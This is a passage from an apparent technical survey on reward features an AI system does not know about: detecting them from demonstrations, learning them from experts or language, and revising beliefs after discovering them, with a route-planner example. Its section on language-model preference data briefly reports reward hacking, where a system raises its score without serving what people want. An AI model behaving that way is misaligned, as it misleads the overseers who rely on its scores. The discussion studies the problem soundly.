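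A low β doesn't indicate which feature is at fault. The method Merker and colleagues presented in May 2026 can identify one because it starts from a list of features. They give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on the product of a feature's β and its weight. If that product is zero, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

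Their clue is variation. Someone who takes care to keep a cup upright will hold it at nearly the same angle every time, while its distance from the laptop may vary widely if she isn't thinking about the laptop. The method works in these steps:

1. A language model removes the features that don't matter for the task.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
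3. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or didn't attend to the feature.
4. It finds the most probable set of neglected features, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations.
5. When it learns the weights, it gives the new demonstrations high β on the features it named and low β on the rest.

In the simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then received up to five more. These requests did better than random ones. But a feature can vary little even when the user isn't controlling it. If every road she has driven was equally loud, noise wouldn't vary at all, and by this test she would seem to have controlled it carefully.

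The user study tested the robot's requests for demonstrations but not its ability to detect a missing feature. The researchers told 12 people all four objectives of the task, and the robot's explanation always named the right feature. Demonstrations given after an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without explaining, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. Much of the gain came from the method's last step. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations did change what people attended to. After only watching the robot, participants often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

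In October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. The robot first rebuilds its prior. It keeps what the demonstrations taught it about well-covered features, discards what they seemed to show about neglected ones, and puts the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It then shows the two paths for which the person's choice should reduce its uncertainty most, and these tend to differ on the neglected features.

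In simulation, this beat standard preference learning by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the rebuilt prior and an explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The robot again had the correct diagnosis from the start. If it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards what it had learned about that feature.

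When a system asks people to focus on one feature, their answers don't show how that feature compares with the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, this caused the benefit of the explanations to peak after a few questions and then decline. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature. If the route planner asked the user to think only about noise, she would choose B. That would show that she dislikes noise, but not whether she dislikes it enough to outweigh A's 7-point lead.

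Both methods start from a given list, so they could help a planner that has noise on its list but too little data about it. If noise isn't on the list, the planner has no noise readings whose variation it could measure, and it can't deliberately pick two routes that differ in noise. A long list from a language model would make such omissions rarer, but the filter can reintroduce them. In the May experiments, the language model had instructions to reject a feature if it was unclear whether it would meaningfully affect the task. That is sensible for a typical person, but for a user with migraines it could remove the feature she cares about most.

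A β test could complement these methods because it doesn't require naming the missing feature. If the listed features all look well covered and β is still low, the designer has some reason to look for features that aren't on the list. Neither 2026 paper tests this combination.

### Preference data for language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one score to them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) studies what happens when these judgements are affected by hidden context, meaning anything that isn't part of the model's input. One example is who made the judgement. A feature that people noticed but the input leaves out would have the same effect.

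"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that ordinary preference learning implicitly combines people's judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote. Suppose six residents prefer route A to route B by 3 points each, and four prefer B by 20 points each because only they mind noise. If each resident picks the route they prefer, the learned score puts A ahead, although B is better by 6.2 points on average. The score also can't reveal that noise is missing from the model, because the same 6-to-4 split could come from people who all mildly prefer A and choose somewhat randomly.

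A model can output a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something outside the input may affect the judgements. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that such a model averages over the hidden context separately for each option, so it can't represent that several judgements come from the same person. It couldn't distinguish a group of ten residents in which four always mind noise and six never do from a group in which all ten mind it two days in five. A developer who records who made each judgement can find those four and ask them why they mind.

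A wide range doesn't show whether the missing information is about the answers or the people judging them. The range can also be narrow when information is missing, because preference data can reveal an omitted criterion only if that criterion affected somebody's choice. For example, if none of the raters notices that an answer cites a study that doesn't exist, they may all prefer that answer.

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons can point to an underspecified feature. In the earlier example, where every loud road has four lanes, models that penalise noise and models that penalise lanes would disagree about a quiet four-lane road. If all the models penalised lanes, they would all wrongly penalise that road, and there would be no disagreement to reveal the error.

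*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports this kind of shared error. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at what people want. They didn't eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. More variety among the models therefore helps, but it can't supply information that the comparisons never recorded.

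Rubrics have a similar weakness. Adding judges would reduce errors in marking the listed items. But if no item covers a misleading tone, for example, the reward would not reflect it, even if the judges agreed on every mark. A developer could at least give judges a space to write down what they disliked about an answer that scored well.

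## Finding or being taught the missing feature

A planner that suspects its formula is missing a feature still recommends route A until the feature is added. It could look more closely at its options, explore at random, or get help from a person or a language model. All of these take time, so the designer needs to know when a search is worth starting.

### When it pays to refine an option

London and Mohseni prove that an agent should expect to gain by refining its best option before acting, as long as two conditions hold. They model refinement as splitting an act into two versions that the agent had not distinguished before. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values the agent will assign to the two versions after thinking them through. Let *q* be the probability that an agent who simply chose the act would have ended up with the first version. The agent doesn't know these numbers yet but has beliefs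 about them, which must satisfy:

- The refinement reflection principle: the act's current value equals E[*q* · *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *u*₂]. The agent doesn't expect closer thought to make the act look better or worse on average.
- Refinement uncertainty: the agent gives some probability to *u*₁ and *u*₂ being different.

The proof needs only the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average and exceeds it whenever the numbers differ. After refining, the agent can choose the better version, so its expected value rises.

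Suppose an option worth 10 splits into two equally likely versions worth 14 and 6. If it was the agent's best option, the agent now picks the version worth 14 and gains 4. If a rival option was worth 11, the agent would have picked the rival, so refining the first option gains 3. The theorem doesn't cover this second case, because it is about refining the act that currently ranks first. Refining a lower-ranked act can gain nothing. If the versions had been worth 10.5 and 9.5, the agent would still have picked the rival.

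The gain of 3 also depends on the agent being able to choose the version. If a coin toss decides between 14 and 6 after the choice, the option is still worth 10 and the rival is better. If the agent can see the coin land before choosing, it gets 14 half the time and takes the rival the other half. That averages 12.5, a gain of only 1.5, which is the ordinary value of information.

London and Mohseni state a different choice rule when they set up the model, which multiplies each act's utility by the probability that the agent will perform it. If the option and its rival each have a probability of one half, the products are 5 and 5.5 before refinement. After refinement, the option's two versions have products of 3.5 and 1.5, while the rival's is still 5.5. Refining therefore appears to gain nothing, and the agent passes up an option worth 14. Splitting an act divides its probability, so this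 rule penalises any finer description. The theorem and its proof compare utilities alone, which is the sensible reading.

Noise breaks the reflection principle. Suppose route A has a noise level of 1 if the user leaves at six and 4 if she leaves at eight, and takes the same minutes and fuel either way. The two versions are worth −30 and −42. Both are below the −26 that the planner assigns to A, so no weighted average of them can equal −26. By the planner's reckoning, learning about noise makes its best option 4 points worse. If the planner had already discounted A to −36, halfway between the two versions, the principle would hold. A would still rank just ahead of B at −37, and after refining, the planner would gain 6 points by choosing the six o'clock departure.

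The discovery is the same in both cases, but the theorem applies only when the planner's score already includes the right average penalty for a feature it can't name. London and Mohseni treat the principle as a requirement of rationality, but a planner that got its formula from a designer has no particular reason to satisfy it.

Costs can also cancel the gain. If every refinement costs *c*, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the best policy is to keep refining while the next gain is at least *c*. With gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a cost of 1, the agent refines twice and nets 2.5. But gains don't have to shrink. A planner might well think of scenery before noise, even if distinguishing scenery gains only 0.5 and then distinguishing noise gains 3. Under this policy it would make neither distinction, although making both would net 1.5.

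Refinement can sometimes make it unnecessary to know the weights. London and Mohseni consider an agent torn between two acts, each better by one of its values. If the agent's beliefs allow it, splitting one act may reveal a version that is at least as good as every other option by both values and better by one. Route A at six o'clock is such a version. It takes 20 minutes and 3 units of fuel, compared with 25 minutes and 4 units for B, and is equally quiet. A planner with noise readings can recommend it without knowing how much the user minds noise.

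### Searching alone

A Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice, specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state and the reward for reaching it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the model to an agent that doesn't know all of its actions. The agent's *explore* action leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent didn't know about.

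The chance of success is D(*j*, *t*), where *j* is the number of actions still to be found in that state and *t* − 1 is the number of failed attempts so far. It might rise with *t*, as it does when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has less surface left to check after each failure. It might also fall, as when a mathematician who can't find a proof begins to doubt that there is one. It stays constant if exploring means testing random candidates.

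The agent can learn to play nearly optimally exactly when

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

or when some attempt is certain to succeed. "Nearly optimally" means that for any margin of error and any tolerated risk of failure, the agent's average reward eventually comes within that margin of the best achievable. The impossibility half of the result assumes that an undiscovered action could earn more than the known ones. It also assumes at least two states. With a single state, the agent may know that *j* actions are missing there, and D(*j*, *t*) replaces D(1, *t*). With more states, the sum uses D(1, *t*) even if the agent knows that many actions are missing, because the state that matters most might contain only one of them.

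The condition comes from the chance of missing a lone action on all *T* attempts, which is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, *t*). This product is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the D(1, *t*), so it goes to zero as *T* grows if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, the product stays above some positive number for every *T*.

| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Sum | Attempts needed to cut the chance of a miss to 1% |
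|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | Infinite | 90 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | Infinite | 99 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | Finite | No number is enough |

Halpern, Rong and Saxena work out the last case. After *t* attempts, the chance that the agent has found nothing is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which is always above one half. Even knowing that exactly one action is missing, and what its reward is, doesn't help the agent.

Their algorithm, URMAX, builds on the earlier RMAX, which assumes that every poorly tested action leads to the highest possible reward and so keeps trying such actions until it has good estimates of their effects. URMAX treats *explore* in the same way, but stops exploring a state after K₀ attempts. K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which the sum of D(1, *t*) reaches ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is a bound on the number of states and δ is the tolerated risk of failure. With ten states, a 5 per cent risk and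 a constant 1-in-20 chance of success, K₀ is 134. URMAX doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions or the highest reward. It starts with low guesses and raises them repeatedly. Between rounds, it follows its current policy long enough that the next round of testing can't drag down its average reward.

The running time depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum over *T* attempts grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln *T*, URMAX runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the required precision. If the sum grows like ln(ln *T* + 1), the time is exponential. It then takes about 10⁴³ attempts for the sum to reach 4.6, the level that guarantees at most a 1 per cent chance of a miss. Halpern, Rong and Saxena give learning to fly a helicopter as an easy case, because the controls can be divided into finitely many settings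 and testing these at random gives a constant chance of success.

URMAX finds new actions and observes the true reward of each one it tries. A route planner that explored this way might find a new road, but it would still score the road by minutes and fuel. But the calculation of the chance of a miss also applies to open questions. Suppose the user knows one thing the planner is missing, but she is getting bored, so her chance of mentioning it is one quarter for the first question, one ninth for the second, one sixteenth for the third, and so on. This is the case in the last row of the table, and there is at least an even chance that she never mentions it, however often the planner asks. The designer would do better to change the question or ask somebody else.

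The agent also has to be given D in advance. An estimate that the next question has a 15 per cent chance of revealing a feature gives only the first term of the sum. Whether the search can succeed depends on how that chance falls after repeated failures.

### Learning from an expert

Exploration is a slow way to find a feature that someone else already knows about. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides give the example of a system that prescribes a drug. A senior pharmacologist objects because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. Her objection corrects the decision and introduces a variable that the system didn't have.

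Their agent describes each state by a list of variables. For every action, it learns which variables influence which others one step later, and it learns a decision tree that gives the reward. It can gain new variables and actions from an expert in three situations:

- The agent is doing badly. If its recent losses exceed the expert's tolerance, or an episode drags on too long, the expert says that a different action would have been better in the last step. This may be an action the agent had never heard of.
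- Two pieces of advice conflict. Suppose the expert says on Monday that B would have been better than A, and on Sunday that A would have been better than B. If minutes and fuel are the same on both days, the planner can't make sense of this, so it asks which variable differed. The expert answers "noise", because A is quiet on Sundays.
- The rewards don't fit. If one trip on A gets −42 and another gets −30, and both took 20 minutes and 3 units of fuel, no formula in minutes and fuel can give both numbers. The planner asks for a variable that affects the reward and isn't yet in its formula.

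The expert deliberately keeps its advice about actions vague. It refers to "the last step" without fully describing the situation, since that might involve dozens of variables the agent doesn't know. The agent first assumes that its own variables describe the situation well enough. If a conflict arises, the agent learns that this assumption was wrong and what to ask about. Innes and Lascarides contrast this with models that represent unawareness as an unlimited supply of hidden states. Hidden states don't correspond to concepts with explicit meanings, so an agent can't easily use them to phrase a question.

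When the agent learns of a new variable, it rebuilds its model. It has no past readings of the variable, so it can't fairly compare a model that includes the variable with one that doesn't. It drops its old counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as starting assumptions. Suppose it was 80 per cent sure that travel time depends only on the hour and 20 per cent sure that it depends on nothing. With the setting used in the experiments, these fall to 72 and 18 per cent, and the same two hypotheses with noise added get 8 and 2 per cent. The agent keeps its estimates of how good each state is until new evidence comes in.

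The first test was a small problem with six yes-or-no variables and four actions, in which a robot fetches coffee and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The agent started with one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner had coffee. The second test was a factory problem with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. There the agent started with four actions and believed that only connecting two parts mattered. It converged on optimal behaviour in both problems, faster than a version that restarted its learning after each discovery.

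A more tolerant expert revealed less. In the coffee problem, such an expert never mentioned that the robot could fetch the umbrella, because staying dry added little to the reward and the robot was already doing well enough. The main theorem likewise guarantees only that the agent's long-run loss falls to the expert's tolerance, and only if every variable affects the best action in some situation. If the route user tolerates losses of up to 10 points a trip, she will never mention noise, which causes a loss of only 5 points.

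Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes a mistake. The agent stores each piece of advice as a permanent truth, so a single mistake can mislead it. Suppose the user mixes up A and B one morning and says that A would have been better. The planner finds a conflict with her earlier advice and asks what was different that day. She might say that it was raining, and the planner would add rain to its model. The method also assumes that the same situation always gets the same reward, so if she gave a lower rating because she slept badly, the planner would search for a missing variable. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

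### Teaching a feature by showing it

The expert in that method only has to name a variable, and the agent can observe it from then on. A robot usually also needs a way to compute the feature from its sensors. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let people teach this directly. They call their method FERL, for Feature Expansive Reward Learning. When the robot's β for a correction falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a feature, and the teaching goes as follows:

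1. The person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The recorded path is called a feature trace.
2. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights.
3. The robot turns each trace into comparisons. The feature should be stronger at any point on the trace than at any later point, so a trace of 31 points yields 465 ordered pairs.
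4. It trains a small neural network φ to agree with these pairs, using the formula P(*s* is stronger than *s*′) = *e*^φ(*s*) / (*e*^φ(*s*) + *e*^φ(*s*′)). A further term in the training makes all the starting points equally strong and all the end points equally weak.
5. It rescales the new feature, adds it to its list with a weight of zero, and goes back to the correction that it couldn't explain, which now gives the feature a weight.

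People never have to put a number on the feature, which they tend to do unreliably. If a trace has to start partway through the feature's range, the person can say where, for example at 50 per cent.

The researchers first taught a real robot arm six features and compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 test positions. Height above the table and closeness to a laptop needed only about four traces. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed many more, and the robot learned only its general shape. The network's raw input was 27 numbers for the positions of joints and objects, plus the orientation of the hand. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly hard because of accidental correlations between them, so the reported results use one or the other.

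Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were less accurate than the experts', though not significantly so (*p* = 0.096), and were much closer in accuracy to the experts' features than to random ones. Most of the complaints were about having to drag a robot arm with a mouse because of the pandemic.

The more important test was whether taught features led to better rewards than those a neural network learned directly from demonstrations.

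| Who taught the features | One feature missing | All features taught from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | FERL more accurate | FERL more accurate overall, clearly so with two or three features |
| Novices, in a simulator | FERL more accurate | No reliable advantage |

In the test with novices, the rival network had an advantage because it learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. But experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that taught FERL how to weigh the novices' features, so the novices never taught a complete reward. Bobu and colleagues expect better results with a physical arm.

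The experimenters also told the novices which features to teach. Someone who interrupts a robot has to work out what bothered her, and the study doesn't show whether people can do that. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for anyone to demonstrate by moving the robot's arm.

FERL can build features only from the robot's existing inputs, so a user's list of roads ranked from loudest to quietest would barely help a planner that receives only travel time and fuel use. If the planner also receives traffic counts and road surfaces, the network might learn a reasonable proxy for noise, along with any accidental correlations in the user's list.

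### Language as the source of features

People can often state a goal like "somewhere quiet" more easily than they can demonstrate it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the cooperative game in which a robot learns a person's hidden reward parameter. It replaces the single parameter with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12" and adds "no dairy" when asked.

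Exact calculation is impossible with so many potential goals, so a method called GOOD approximates it. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the person hasn't stated, and discards unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A set's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a set that wins three and loses one scores 75 per cent. The agent acts on the sets with high, stable scores and can ask about the others.

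Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each domain, at least one version matched or beat systems that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring, though human raters ranked the methods similarly on some of the tasks.

A smaller experiment tested finding a goal separately from recognising it. It used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method picked it every time. A language model asked directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, was right only 56 to 63 per cent of the time. The pairwise method can only rank the candidates it is given, so when a language model had to generate them, the method's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, about the same as every other method.

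In the formal game, the reward is the number of current goals that are satisfied. If the user's goals are "quick", "cheap on fuel" and "quiet", route A satisfies two and route B satisfies one, so A gets the higher reward even though the planner now takes noise into account. The planner still has to learn how much the user minds the noise.

GOOD uses a language model to check proposed goals against the conversation alone. The person can read the list and object, but if she doesn't, a plausible goal that she never had may stay on the list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also uses her actions, to settle what an ambiguous description meant. With open-ended goals, its method did significantly better than GOOD or than either source of evidence alone. If the user asks for "a nice drive" and then avoids two loud roads, her choices suggest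 "quiet" rather than "scenic", as long as the quiet roads aren't also the scenic ones.

An assistant that acts while it is still guessing its user's goal can commit to a guess too early. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches somebody assemble coloured blocks and must generate possible goals from scratch at every step. Help that comes too late is of little use, and helping with the wrong goal can waste a lot of time. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticises an earlier system, CASPER, for settling on a single interpretation of what its user is doing. It instead proposes a particle filter, which keeps several hypotheses and reweights them as evidence arrives.

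Goals like these describe what somebody wants now, whereas a reward feature should apply to roads she has never driven. Andi Peng and colleagues published a method called ALGAE in 2024. A language model proposes features that might explain a person's demonstrations, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then gives them weights. The two steps alternate, so a proposed feature has to help explain what the person did. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Arduin Findeis and colleagues (2024), applies a similar check to preference data for language models. A language model suggests principles that could explain why people preferred one answer to another, and the method keeps those that best help a language model reproduce the original choices.

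Reproducing past choices is a weak check when there are many proposals. Suppose a language model suggests 50 criteria for ten choices between roads, and none of them has anything to do with what people want. Each has about a 5.5 per cent chance of agreeing with at least eight of the ten choices, so two or three will probably pass. The designer should therefore test those that pass on new choices, preferably between roads that the criteria rank differently. Even then, a criterion that predicts choices may only be correlated with the one people care about, as the number of lanes might be with noise.

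A language model could easily suggest noise as a feature the route planner lacks, because people have written a great deal about noisy roads. Features that nobody has put into words are harder to find this way. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, starts from the data instead. It trains a network to describe the difference between two answers with a few numbers out of many possible ones, finds which of these predict people's preferences, and only then uses a language model to describe them. This could find a pattern that no one had thought to propose, but only if the numerical representation of the text contains it, and the description still has to use existing words.

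The user can also use her own word for a feature. If she calls a road "rattly", a system like GOOD can store the word immediately, but its language model will interpret it by how other people use it. She may mean something about the road surface, the lorries or her own car. The planner could ask her to rank ten familiar roads from most to least rattly, which would give it 45 pairwise comparisons of the kind that FERL learns from. With sound or vibration recordings for those roads, it could start to learn what she means.

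## Revising beliefs and values after a discovery

After the designer adds noise to the formula, the planner still holds a year's worth of beliefs that it formed without considering noise. It could keep all, some or none of them. The best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged.

### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose the planner gives a road a 0.6 probability of being clear in the morning and 0.4 of being congested, and then learns that it can flood. If the planner gives flooding a probability of 0.2, reverse Bayesianism splits the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so "clear" gets 0.48 and "congested" gets 0.32. The name refers to running Bayes' rule backwards. If the planner later learns that the road isn't flooded, Bayes' rule divides both numbers by 0.8, which restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

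Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper that reached its journal form in 2013, derive the rule from preferences. As in their later theory of undiscovered consequences, a state specifies what each action would lead to. With two actions and two consequences there are four states. A third consequence makes nine, and a third action instead makes eight, because each old state splits in two. The agent obeys the usual axioms of expected utility before and after the discovery, and two more axioms connect the two stages when the discovery is a consequence:

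- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as it did before.
- Awareness consistency: suppose two new options match two old ones in every old state, and pay the same as each other in every new state. The agent then ranks them as it ranked the old ones.

The flood example shows how these axioms fix the ratio of the probabilities of "clear" and "congested". Before the discovery, a ticket worth 2 points if the road is clear and a ticket worth 3 points if it is congested are both worth 1.2 points, so the planner is indifferent between them. After the discovery, suppose both tickets pay nothing in a flood. Awareness consistency keeps the planner indifferent, and invariant risk preferences keep the prizes worth 2 and 3 points. Twice the new probability of "clear" must therefore equal three times the new probability of "congested". New probabilities of 0.48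 and 0.32 satisfy this, and both tickets are then worth 0.96 points.

When the discovery is a new action, a similar axiom keeps each old state's total probability unchanged and divides it among the finer states. The theory also covers links between actions and outcomes that the agent had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. Someone who learns of this link has to give a positive probability to states that had zero probability before, which Bayes' rule can't do.

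Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability a discovery should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) narrows the choice with an additional assumption.

A missing feature causes a different problem. The planner's ranking of "20 minutes, 3 units of fuel" and "25 minutes, 4 units of fuel" reverses after the planner learns how loud routes A and B are. If these are old consequences, the planner has broken the axiom on risk preferences by correcting a mistake. In Karni and Vierø's framework, a consequence should include everything that matters to the agent, so a discovery can split a state but not a consequence. Their rule may suit the planner's beliefs about floods, but it doesn't justify keeping the planner's values fixed when the list of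 what matters was incomplete.

### When the discovery bears on the old possibilities

Even for beliefs, the ratios sometimes ought to change. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give three examples:

- Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity. They could still ask whether the measured speed of light would always be the same or would depend on how fast the investigator was moving. Becoming aware of the theory, and then accepting it, changed their relative confidence in the two answers.
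- You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, and an affair becomes less likely relative to friendship.
- You know that a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think that the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller is now more likely relative to a comedy.

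The first two are expansions and the third is a refinement, so limiting the rule to one kind of awareness growth wouldn't fix it. Steele and Stefánsson also considered a weaker rule, on which the old ratios hold only *conditional on* the possibilities the agent had before. In a refinement, those possibilities still cover everything, so the weaker rule gives the same answer as the original and also fails in the cinema example.

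*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two examples that are harder to deal with because they have the same form but call for opposite answers. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If every old ratio has to stay the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

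In the second example, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so "heads", "tails" and "lion" each get 0.5. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. Suppose the new possibility gets 0.2 in both examples. The sensible revisions are:

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
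| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the singer example, the landlord and Bob keep their probability ratio, and the probability of "a tenant" rises to 0.6. In the coin example, heads and tails keep their ratio, and the lion becomes less probable. Steele and Stefánsson had proposed applying the rule only to pairs of possibilities for which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. Mahtani shows that this restriction works for the singer, a kind of case it wasn't designed for, but makes the coin more likely to land tails because its design varies.

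No rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations can handle both cases correctly. Mahtani attributes this to people's attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Hearing about another tenant would astonish you if you had often stayed in this cosy flat, but not if you were visiting for the first time and it looked like shared accommodation. A person can draw on such attitudes when revising. A planner with two variables has no such attitudes towards noise, so the designer has to decide which ratios to keep.

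### Replies and generalisations

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by separating two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its probabilities to the revised set. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and can't be stated properly without an account of the first. In the coin example, the first stage would have to classify the Stonehenge outcome as a way of landing tails.

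If every discovery is a refinement, as de Canson argues, the planner should already have had an entry for "something else" alongside "clear" and "congested", and discovering flooding would split that entry. Steele and Stefánsson object that "everything else" is only well defined relative to a set of all possibilities, which the agent can't access. They accept that people can entertain very abstract propositions, but they don't think rationality clearly requires people to entertain this one.

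Pettigrew applied the standard arguments for Bayes' rule to awareness growth. These arguments support the same response to new evidence but different rules for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to awareness growth much less tightly than the response to new evidence.

The economists have relaxed the rule themselves. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) allows a discovery to rule out old states as well as add new ones. Suppose an injured athlete thinks that a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that otherwise he will be ready next year. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he won't compete next month and may never compete again. The probability of the state in which the drug worked quickly falls to zero. The rule preserves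 ratios only between the probabilities of old states that are still possible, and here only one is, so the rule has no ratio to preserve.

Karni and colleagues point out that timing can matter. If the athlete first adds the risk of never competing and only later realises that the drug can't help him next month, he might take it between the two discoveries. They also report that the axiom on risk preferences is redundant, because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that the other axioms imply it.

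In a preliminary note, *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is unsure of its prior. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to a prior that divides the probability equally between two possibilities, and 10 per cent to one that divides it 2 to 1. It acts on the most probable prior, so it starts with equal odds. A discovery then splits each possibility in two, and there are many ways to divide the probability within each. Suppose the agent considers ten versions of the first prior, at 9 per cent each, and one version of the second, still at 10 per cent. It now acts on the version of the second prior and appears to have abandoned equal odds, although every version preserves the ratio of the prior it came from.

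This reversal depends on the agent picking a single version. If it averaged over all the versions, its probability for the first possibility would be 51.7 per cent before and after. A planner that acts on its single most probable set of weights could show the same reversal. If adding noise split the leading set into many versions, a rival set could become the most probable simply because it had been split less.

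In 2024, Christoph Becker and colleagues reported two pre-registered experiments testing whether people follow the rule when they meet events they could not have foreseen. The participants didn't depart systematically from reverse Bayesianism, though they didn't seem to expect an unknown event when nothing suggested one. Ma and Schipper had earlier tested the assumption that such discoveries leave risk preferences unchanged and couldn't reject it, but the surprises in their study were only extra outcomes in lotteries. These results support the rule as a description of how people add one more outcome to their beliefs, but they don't bear on cases like the surprise party, where the discovery changes what the old evidence means.

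### Expecting to change one's mind

There is more agreement on what an agent may expect before a discovery. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. If P is the agent's present probability function and P⁺ is the one it would have after becoming more aware, then

P(*A* | my later probabilities are P⁺) = P⁺(*A*)

If an agent can list the probability functions it might later have, its present probability for *A* should therefore equal the average of the probabilities those functions give *A*, weighted by how likely each function is. The principle applies only if growing awareness is all that happens in between. It doesn't require the agent to defer to a later self on mind-altering drugs, for example.

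Someone who violates the principle can accept a set of bets that each look fair and together guarantee a loss. Suppose the planner thinks there is an even chance that greater awareness will lower its probability that the user takes route B tomorrow to 0.4. Yet on the assumption that this happens, it now puts the probability at 0.6. It should be willing to buy these three bets:

| Bet | Price | What it pays |
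|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 if its probability falls to 0.4 and she takes B |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 if its probability doesn't fall to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 if its probability falls to 0.4 |

The bets cost the planner 0.70 in total. If its probability that she takes B doesn't fall to 0.4, the planner collects 0.60 and loses 0.10. If the probability does fall to 0.4, the planner collects 0.20 from the third bet. A bookmaker then offers it 0.40 in return for a promise to pay 1 if she takes B. The planner accepts because the price now looks fair. The first bet covers whatever the planner owes on that promise, so it again loses 0.10 overall (0.20 + 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.10).

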